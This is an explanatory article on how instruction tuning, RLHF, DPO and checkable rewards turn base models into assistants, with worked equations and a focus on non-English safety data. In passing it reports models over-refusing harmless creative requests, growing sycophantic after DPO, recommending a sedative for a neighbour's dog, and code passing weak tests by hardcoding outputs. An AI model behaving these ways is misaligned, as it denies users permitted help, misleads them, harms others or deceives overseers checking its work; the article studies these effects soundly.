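# Instruction tuning and alignment tuning: how they make language models follow instructions, and their side effects across languages

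## From predicting text to following instructions

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it in stages, and the first and largest, pretraining, teaches it to continue text of any kind. Shorter stages then turn it into an assistant, a system that treats what a person types as a request. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests and good answers, and alignment tuning uses judgements of which answers are better or safer. Today's assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are products of both. Developers also rely on these stages to keep assistants from giving abusive, dangerous or false answers. Most of the data for these stages is in English, but users write in many languages.

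### What a base model does with a question

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common English word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. The Swiss model family Apertus began with a fixed list of 131,072 tokens (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

During pretraining the model receives a stretch of text and, at each position, gives every token on its list a probability of coming next. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that really follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that this token becomes a little more likely. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training lowers the quantity

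L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the next-token objective. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.7 to the total; at 0.01 it adds about 4.6. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer, and so the stage can run on enormous collections. The first Apertus models learned from 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from up to 5.9 trillion, according to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*.

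The result is a base model. It generates text by picking a token according to the probabilities it has computed, adding the token to the text and repeating. The training objective does not distinguish between answering a question and continuing a document in which the question might have appeared.

In an invented example, someone types "Why do onions make my eyes water?" A base model might continue with "Why does garlic smell so strong? Why do potatoes turn green?" A tuned model might reply that cutting an onion releases an irritating gas and the eyes make tears to wash it out. The base model's continuation is a good prediction because questions on the web often appear in quizzes, lists and exam papers, where another question follows.

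Real base models did behave this way. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more phrases of the same sort. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares GPT-3's responses to several prompts with those of InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3. One prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote a story. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. The researchers picked the prompts to illustrate the failure, so they don't show how common it was, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time.

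That last detail means the ability was already there. Users could often draw it out by writing a request as a document whose natural continuation was the answer, such as by putting "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described tuning as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. If that is right, tuning mostly makes some existing behaviours more likely than others. Abusive and dangerous material that a model learned from the web may then remain in it, and may appear in its output when an input is unlike anything in the tuning data.

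### The order of training

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is usually the first step after pretraining. People or other models write good answers to a set of instructions, and the model trains on those pairs. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. Datasets have since grown much larger. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for tuning an open model, has 9.01 million samples in its SFT mix.

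The next stage, preference tuning, uses judgements of answers rather than example answers to copy. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and these rankings were used to train a reward model, a network that gives an answer a single score. The language model then generated answers to about 31,000 further prompts and was trained to increase their scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

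Safety tuning trains a model on harmful requests paired with a refusal or a harmless reply, or on comparisons that favor the safer answer. Developers often mix such data into the two earlier stages, so the name refers to the purpose of the data, not to a fixed stage of training. The term "alignment tuning" covers both preference tuning and safety tuning. InstructGPT had hardly any safety tuning. During its training, labelers put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful, and Ouyang and colleagues left refusals to later work.

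### From 2021 to 2026

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, September 2021) introduced FLAN, a base model with 137 billion parameters tuned on more than 60 existing research datasets, each rewritten as instructions. With no worked examples in either model's prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, all from kinds of task absent from FLAN's tuning data. These were academic tasks such as reading comprehension, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas. OpenAI trained InstructGPT using the customers' own prompts, and on January 27, 2022 it announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its paid service. ChatGPT followed in November of that year, and DPO in 2023.

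Developers have since added more stages. Many now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, without using human preferences. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, lists SFT followed by preference tuning as a common pattern. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that developers often skip preference tuning when a program can check the answers. The *Rufus-Air* recipe has eight stages: SFT, three rounds of reinforcement learning, three stages for tool use, and finally RLHF for qualities that no program can verify.

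Tuning also takes a larger share of the effort. The biggest Olmo 3 model took about 47 days to pretrain and 9 days for everything after that, including repeated runs to find good settings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation during use.

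The goals of tuning have also become more explicit. Xu and colleagues trained the smaller Apertus 1.5 model towards a public charter of principles in a final stage. Anthropic (2026) says the later training of its Claude models aims at the values in a written constitution.

Training a model on instruction data before the tuning stages begin complicates any comparison of the model before and after tuning. Ettinger and colleagues did this with Olmo 3 to prepare it for tuning. Such a base model has already been trained on examples of requests and answers, so testing it before tuning no longer shows the effect of training on raw web text alone, as it more or less did with GPT-3.

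### Four kinds of harm

"Harmful output" covers several behaviours, and researchers test each with different inputs. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, ran several such tests on the same models.

| Kind of harm | What the model receives | What the researchers count |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuation | The opening of a sentence, often one that invites abuse | Toxicity (insulting, threatening or hateful language) on a scale from 0 to 1, usually from an automatic classifier; Li and colleagues took the worst of five continuations |
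| Compliance with harmful requests | A request for something dangerous or abusive, such as malware | The harmful rate: the share of responses that supply it |
| False statements | Questions that tempt people into popular errors, or a text to summarise | The share of true answers, or of summaries with invented facts |
| Bias | Stereotyped statements, or pairs of sentences about different groups | How often the model agrees, or how much likelier it finds one sentence of the pair |

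A model can improve in one row and not in another because each row tests a different behavior. Training a model to refuse requests for malware, for example, may not stop it from completing a half-written insult, because the insult contains no request to refuse. Some of these behaviors also conflict. OpenAI warned in 2022 that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse, because it also follows harmful instructions better.

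Preference data can also improve some behaviours while worsening others. Li and colleagues tuned four base models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 conversations from a public Anthropic dataset, each with a chosen and a rejected reply. The models became better at recognising wrongdoing. They initially failed to flag an average of 56.8% of 983 descriptions of immoral acts, but missed about 40% after preference tuning. Toxicity hardly changed, while truthfulness fell by about a quarter and agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 40% to over 80%.

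The data explains the toxicity result. Of the chosen replies, 5.7% were highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. Copying the chosen replies during SFT therefore taught some toxicity, and the later comparison of chosen with rejected replies removed a little of it. For the bias result, the researchers suggest that people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. That is plausible, but it also points to a weakness in the bias test, which counts "yes" answers and so can't separate prejudice from a general readiness to say yes. The study used small models and a single dataset, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for the systems of 2026. The reason the two results differ should still apply wherever general approval is used as a proxy for a specific kind of safety.

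A model that declined every request would have a harmful rate of zero but be useless, so careful studies also report over-refusal, which is when a model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Anthropic gave its Claude Haiku 5.5 model 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. The model responded safely to all the harmful requests and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones. On 61 harmful coding requests, each run ten times, it refused 84.3% of the time. Results can differ this much between sets of harmful requests, so a harmful rate means little unless readers know which requests were tested.

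### Why most of the data is English

Researchers call a language high-resource if plenty of text in it is available for training, and low-resource if there is little. Studies draw the line in different places. A language can have many speakers and still have relatively little training text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Korean, which has tens of millions of speakers, alongside Basque and Breton as languages of comparatively low volume.

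English is the most common language in pretraining data because so much of the public web is in English. Apertus shows that a developer can include far more languages, but including a language doesn't mean there is as much text in it as in English. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems still do worse in languages that are less common in their training data.

Tuning depends more on the supply of people than on the supply of text. An automatic classifier marked about 96% of InstructGPT's data as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true share might be 99% or higher. The rest was in at least 20 other languages, including Swahili and Tibetan. The prompts came from OpenAI's early customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast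 Asia. They were told to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for, although some used a translation service for simple requests. OpenAI was therefore unlikely to receive a prompt in Swahili or to have a labeler who could judge the response well.

Safety data is also mostly in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were exclusively in English. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), found that English dominates benchmarks, alignment methods and studies of attacks. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 safety publications by Yong and colleagues, which found that even high-resource languages other than English get minimal attention. Developers who test a model only in English cannot see what it does in Bengali, so gaps in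 its training go unnoticed.

A lower harm score after tuning may therefore mean that harmful output has become rarer in general, or only on inputs that resemble the tuning data, which are mostly plain requests in English. InstructGPT's results were an early reason to take the second possibility seriously. The model was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt called for respectful language, but much more toxic when the prompt called for abuse. Telling the two possibilities apart requires testing a model on the same requests in many languages, before and after tuning.

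## Instruction tuning on written examples

Instruction tuning keeps the next-token objective of pretraining, but only the tokens of the written answer count towards the loss, the number that training lowers. For an instruction q and an answer with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) gives the loss as

L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Suppose the instruction is to say "thank you very much" in French and the written answer is "Merci beaucoup". The answer has three tokens, counting the special token that marks its end. The probabilities in this example are made up.

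| Answer token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merci | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| beaucoup | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| End marker | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 4.1 | | 1.3 |

The software calculates how a slight increase in each of the model's parameters would change the total loss, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. After enough steps, the probability of the whole answer has risen from 0.016 to 0.27. The end marker had the highest loss because a base model tends to carry on writing, so the model also learns to stop. During training, it predicts "beaucoup" from the "Merci" in the written example, even if it would have produced a different first word itself.

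Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's first stage for 16 epochs, or passes over the whole dataset. The loss on answers outside the training set began to worsen after the first epoch, which normally means that a model is memorizing its examples. But further epochs raised human ratings, so the researchers picked the final version by reward-model score rather than by loss. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw a similar mismatch and chose among versions by hand. A likely reason is that the loss measures the probability of one person's exact wording, while a request for a story has many good answers.

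### Where the examples come from

The first large instruction datasets reused older research datasets. A typical row might hold two sentences and a label for whether the second follows from the first. A template turns the row into a question ("If the first sentence is true, is the second one true too?") and the label into "yes", "maybe" or "no". For FLAN, Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced a similar model, T0, with 11 billion parameters. Thirty-six people answered an open call for templates, and the collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The organizers excluded all non-English datasets.

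Converting existing research datasets into instructions is cheap, but researchers favor tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, so Ouyang and colleagues paid about 40 contractors to write demonstrations. At first the contractors had to invent the prompts too, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3. When the researchers tuned GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from FLAN or T0, two collections of converted datasets, labelers rated its responses slightly below those of the model tuned on the contractors' demonstrations.

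Models can also write the answers, as in Alpaca, an early dataset of 52,000 examples. The strongest model available may not be the best source of answers. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on correct solutions to mathematics problems. Some solutions came from a larger model and some from a copy of the small model that had already improved through reinforcement learning. Both sources raised mathematics scores, but the copy's solutions helped more on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning. A mix with 30% from the larger model did best. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) applies a related idea, altering outside answers to resemble the model's own output before training on them.

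### Tasks outside the training data

Nobody can write an example for every request, so the value of instruction tuning depends on how well models generalize. Wei and colleagues tested this by sorting their datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and leaving whole clusters out of the training data. For example, before testing whether FLAN could judge if one sentence follows from another, they removed every dataset of that type, along with the similar datasets about paraphrases. Scores on unseen types of task generally rose as they added clusters to the training data, and had not levelled off at seven clusters.

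When the researchers trained on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions, scores on unseen tasks fell substantially. Training T0 with more differently worded prompts for each dataset improved its results on held-out tasks and made it less sensitive to how a question was phrased. If an instruction never changes, a model can lower its loss while ignoring it. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested this with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and found that varying the training prompts with random words markedly improved results under instructions the model had not seen.

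Tuning did not help on every task. On seven tasks that already took the form of finishing a sentence, FLAN beat its base model on only three. The evidence on model size conflicts. Wei and colleagues found that tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports substantial gains for small models and mixed, often marginal ones for large models. But Wei and colleagues controlled the tuning data and tested unseen types of task, whereas the later study compared existing models without controlling for what their tuning data contained.

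### New abilities or a choice of style

Zhou and colleagues tested an extreme version of variety over volume by tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 examples: 750 from community forums such as Stack Exchange, 200 that they wrote themselves and 50 from an existing instruction dataset. The prompts were varied, but the answers shared one helpful style. In human comparisons on 300 prompts, people preferred the resulting model, LIMA, more often than a model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. They rated LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time.

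In separate tests on a smaller model, using 16 times as many examples from one source did not improve results, but using more varied prompts and better answers did. LIMA, which had been trained only on single exchanges, was weak at conversation. Adding 30 example dialogues to its training data raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45% to 76%.

The researchers based the superficial alignment hypothesis on this result. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning only teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to tune it.

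In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tested whether tuned models have the same limits as their base models. They tuned 90 models and compared each one's scores with its base model's, giving the base model worked examples in the prompt instead of tuning it. Tasks that were hard for a base model tended to be hard for its tuned version too, although tuning helped more on tasks close to the tuning data. This is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it, since tuning could make models better at every task without changing the tasks' order of difficulty.

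A sharper test needs a definition of "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's parameters θ

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, in compressed form. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short programs that work, each of which sets an upper limit on that length. On a test of school mathematics, the base models they studied scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. The ability came from pretraining, since the best program they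 found for a 7-billion-parameter model with random parameters scored 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

The main evidence against the hypothesis also comes from mathematics. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with others tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task-specific models did far better at mathematics and at questions that need several steps of reasoning. If tuning only selected a format, the subject of the examples should have mattered much less. Scores often keep rising with more data, long after a model has learned the style.

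Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that 1,000 mathematics problems are still very little information next to the terabytes used in pretraining, and that higher scores may need more. That is fair, but it defends a weaker claim than the original. Zhou and colleagues wrote about formats, while the new definition allows any small addition, including practice at the task itself. Some additions aren't small either, as one base model needed about 6 gigabytes before its mathematics score levelled off. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a thesis, tries to defend the stronger claim by arguing that brief training on reasoning teaches a model to write out steps it could already perform. On that account, it is hard to distinguish a format from an ability. The evidence supports the view that tuning mostly makes existing abilities easier to reach, but not that it changes only style.

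The same may be true of harmful abilities. LIMA's training set included 13 toxic or malicious prompts, each with a full or partial refusal. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit. In one prompt, a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's dog to keep the dog quiet, and LIMA recommended a sedating drug. The sample is tiny, but the model had evidently learned to refuse some requests while keeping the knowledge needed to fulfil others.

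### What copying leaves out

In the French example, the model might also have given some probability to "Merci infiniment", which is a fine answer, or "Merci fromage", which means "thanks cheese". Training on "beaucoup" lowers the probability of both, and most strongly that of the more likely one, which is probably "infiniment". The loss doesn't measure how bad a wrong token is, and training doesn't use the model's own complete answers. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) describes this as a setting with only positive demonstrations. A model can learn that one of its answers is worse than another only if someone judges those answers, and instruction tuning doesn't include that step.

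Training on written examples can also make a model worse at other tasks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT reduced scores on unrelated tasks more than reinforcement learning did, across datasets and model sizes. Smaller training steps reduced the damage, but then the model never got as good at the new task. Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in that it trains on the model's own answers and makes wrong answers less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, describes an experiment that tested these two differences separately. Training on the model's own answers accounted for the whole gap, and making wrong answers less likely had no discernible effect. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers an explanation for the damage, worked out for a very simple model: even when every example is correct, the model also fits the examples'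 style, and that can change answers it previously got right.

Hou and colleagues argue that such comparisons are often unfair to SFT. In their experiment, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while SFT got one correct solution. When they gave SFT the same total, about 138,000 solutions, it matched reinforcement learning on general reasoning, and with the right mix of sources it did better. About 98,000 of those solutions ended in a wrong answer but still helped, possibly because many of their steps were sound. However, the best mix took 90% of its solutions from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the best result still depended on reinforcement learning.

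### Facts the model does not know

A written demonstration may include facts that the base model never learned. Researchers including John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, suspected that training a model to copy such answers teaches it to make things up, because it learns to make confident statements without the knowledge to support them.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect with short factual questions. They asked a base model each question repeatedly and called a fact unknown if it never gave the right answer. During tuning the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results:

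accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of training data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

A model trained on a dataset of half known and half unknown facts should score about 40.6% when it has learned only the known half, and about 36.4% once it has learned the rest. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoids most of this drop. The many epochs that improved InstructGPT's ratings could therefore have caused a similar drop that the ratings didn't show, although epochs of short quiz questions and of long answers are not directly comparable.

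Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, think these hallucinations arise because facts interfere with each other, rather than because the model learns a habit of guessing. They taught a model up to a million invented facts that placed towns in countries. Some towns had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. At a million facts, the model's accuracy on real facts it had known fell by 39 percentage points with realistic names and by at most 4 with codes. A habit of guessing should have done similar damage with both. In their main experiment with real facts, penalizing the model for drifting from the output probabilities of an earlier version of itself cut the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

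These results explain why a model forgets, but Kaplan and colleagues counted only questions that the model could answer before tuning. Inventing details about something it never knew is a different failure, and the habit of guessing does seem to contribute to it. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took ordinary instruction data written by volunteers and checked whether a 4-billion-parameter base model could recall each factual claim. It could not recall about a fifth of them. The researchers then built training sets with the same prompts and the same number of refusals, changing only the share of known claims, and asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people.

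| Known claims in the training answers | Claims supported by evidence | Refusals out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

The training data for every model included 302 refusals, but only the model trained on known claims refused often. The answers it learned to imitate had apparently affected when it refused, as Schulman's conjecture would predict. Refusing more often also meant that it gave fewer correct facts in total. In a test of instruction following, a closely related model refused 30 of 541 requests, and most of those it refused were for harmless creative writing.

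Later training stages can produce similar caution. Becker and colleagues ran the biography test on the versions of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model released after each stage. After SFT, the model refused 9 of the 500 requests, and evidence supported 30.7% of its claims. After preference tuning with DPO, it refused 200, and evidence supported 45.7% of its claims.

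## Training on people's preferences

Preference tuning trains a model on people's judgements of its own answers, which instruction tuning lacks. People give these judgements by comparing answers, and comparisons are easier to collect than written examples. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), people can often say which of two answers is better when they would struggle to write an expert answer themselves.

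### From rankings to a reward model

Before ranking the four to nine answers to an InstructGPT prompt, a labeler rated each one from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Most of the answers came from models that had only been instruction-tuned. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36, minus any ties, which Ouyang and colleagues dropped.

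The reward model was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. The researchers replaced its last layer, which normally produces a probability for every token, with one that produces a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. They also tried 175 billion parameters, but training was less stable and needed far more computation. For each pair, training lowers

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

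where y_w is the answer the labeler preferred, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. That value serves as the predicted probability that a labeler prefers y_w. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model and have used it for paired comparisons since 1952.

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeler had preferred the other answer, that probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training would have changed the parameters much more. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result. The researchers therefore fixed the zero point by shifting all scores until the labelers' own written answers averaged 0.

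The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, since each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within one pass over the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a ranking in one step and averaging their losses.

The reward model predicted the labeler's choice 72.4% of the time for labelers whose rankings it had trained on and 69.6% of the time for other labelers. The labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The reward model therefore predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have, but it was wrong on more than a quarter of pairs.

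### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting

The full objective for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, which training makes as large as possible, is

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here π is the model being trained, π_SFT is a fixed copy of the instruction-tuned model it started from, and E is an average. The first average is over prompts x and the model's own answers y, and the second is over pretraining texts z.

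The first term is the reward. The second is a penalty, with weight β = 0.02, that grows as the model makes an answer more probable than the starting model did. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm in this term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The last term, with weight γ = 27.8, is the next-token objective from pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit the alignment tax, the loss of ability on other tasks, and it largely worked. Raising β a hundredfold did not have the same effect, probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts.

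The penalty can cancel a higher reward. In this invented example, two answers are each 100 tokens long:

| | Reward | Rise in each token's probability | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 5% | 0.02 × 100 × log 1.05 = 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Answer B | 1.5 | 50% | 0.02 × 100 × log 1.5 = 0.81 | 0.69 |

Answer B has the better score from the reward model but the worse total, because the model had to move much further from its starting point to make B likely. With β at 0, B would have the higher total. With β at 2, the penalty for even A's small change would be about 10 points, and the model could hardly learn anything. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained at either extreme, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

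Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model being trained. In each round, InstructGPT generated answers to 512 prompts, and the reward model scored them. Another network with 6 billion parameters, the value function, estimated the total reward to expect. For example, if the estimate was 0.6, PPO made an answer's tokens more probable if the answer earned 0.9 and less probable if it earned 0.3.

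PPO also limits how much one round can change the model. Suppose a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.50 when the model generated it. Once updates have raised this to 0.60, a 20% increase, raising it further does not improve the training objective. The limit is useful because the scores are for answers the model generated at the start of the round, and they become a worse guide as the model changes. The model then generates new answers and the next round begins. InstructGPT's training ran for 500 rounds, or 256,000 answers.

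### Removing the reward model: DPO

PPO needs four networks at once: the model in training, the fixed copy, the reward model and the value function. The model must also generate text throughout training, which is slow. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a much simpler loss has the same best solution as the penalized reward, leaving aside the pretraining term. Their derivation has four steps.

**1. Find the best policy under the penalty.** For any reward r, the probabilities that maximize the average reward minus the penalty are

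π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. To see why, note that the objective for any policy π equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first part doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. If a starting model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1.5 and 0.5, and β is 0.5, then the best policy gives them 0.88 and 0.12.

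**2. Solve for the reward.** The formula for π* is little use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

so anyone who knows the best policy also knows the reward, apart from an amount that depends only on the prompt.

**3. Put this into the preference model.** Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels:

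P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log( π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

**4. Train the model on that probability.** Replacing π* with the model in training, π, and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

This is the reward model's loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward. At the start of training, both ratios are 1, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the preferred answer's log-ratio to +4 and the rejected answer's to −6, the gap is 10. Multiplying it by a β of 0.1 gives 1, so the predicted preference is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31, as in the earlier example. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly have the most influence on each update. When the researchers removed this weighting, the model's text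 could degenerate.

DPO makes training much simpler because it needs no reward model or value function, and the model doesn't generate anything during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue is weaker because the only PPO model the researchers tested there was a public one that did no better than its base model. They therefore used the best of 128 sampled answers as a stand-in for PPO.

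DPO's main drawback is that its comparisons are fixed in advance. PPO can use new, unlabeled prompts and scores the model's current answers, while DPO keeps training on old pairs even after the model has stopped writing anything like them. DPO's loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −2 for the preferred answer and −12 for the other give the same loss as +4 and −6, although in the first case the preferred answer has become less likely than it was at the start. Both answers have then lost probability to answers outside the pair, whose quality the loss does not measure.

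### Feedback from AI models

A language model can also make the comparisons. A developer can write a principle, such as "choose the answer that is less likely to help someone cause harm", and give it to the model with a prompt and two answers. The model's choice replaces the labeler's, and the resulting pairs can train a reward model or be used directly in DPO. Anthropic researchers used this approach in 2022 and called it Constitutional AI. People still decide what counts as better, but by writing the rules instead of judging thousands of cases.

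Olmo 3's DPO data needed hardly any human labelers. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a GPT model judged the answers for 125,000 of the pairs. For another 125,000, the developers skipped judging and had a model with 32 billion parameters write the "preferred" answer and one with 0.6 billion write the "rejected" one, assuming the bigger model would usually do better. Models can learn more from such shortcuts than developers intend. The smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with users regardless of the facts, more than doubled after DPO.

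An AI judge can also grade a single answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the list from the question and a reference answer. It gives each item a weight and labels it essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For a medical question, an essential item might be a warning to seek urgent care, and an optional one might be brevity. Another model checks the answer against each item, and the weighted total is the reward. The item scores make it easier to see why an answer scored badly than a reward model's single number does. But training then depends heavily on the model that does the checking, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes.

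### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks can be scored without judgement. A program can compare the last line of a mathematics solution with the known result, or run code on test cases, and return 1 for success and 0 for failure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) credits DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with showing how well such rules can work on their own. Suitable tasks are fairly plentiful. *K2-Think* (2025) describes training on nearly 92,000 checkable prompts in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables.

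Many developers now pair these rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without a value function. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the software compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 8 of 32 attempts at a problem are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 32 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so difficulty matters a great deal. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the developers of the Chinese model GLM-5 kept mathematics and science problems that their previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models could solve.

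A rule only checks the cases it covers, so if the tests for a program try just three inputs, a program with those three outputs written into it will pass. More importantly, no simple program can tell whether an answer is insulting, misleading or dangerous. The number at the end of a solution is also the same in Swahili as in English, but insults differ between languages. For harmful output, developers still need a human or artificial judge that can read the language.

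### How laboratories combine the signals

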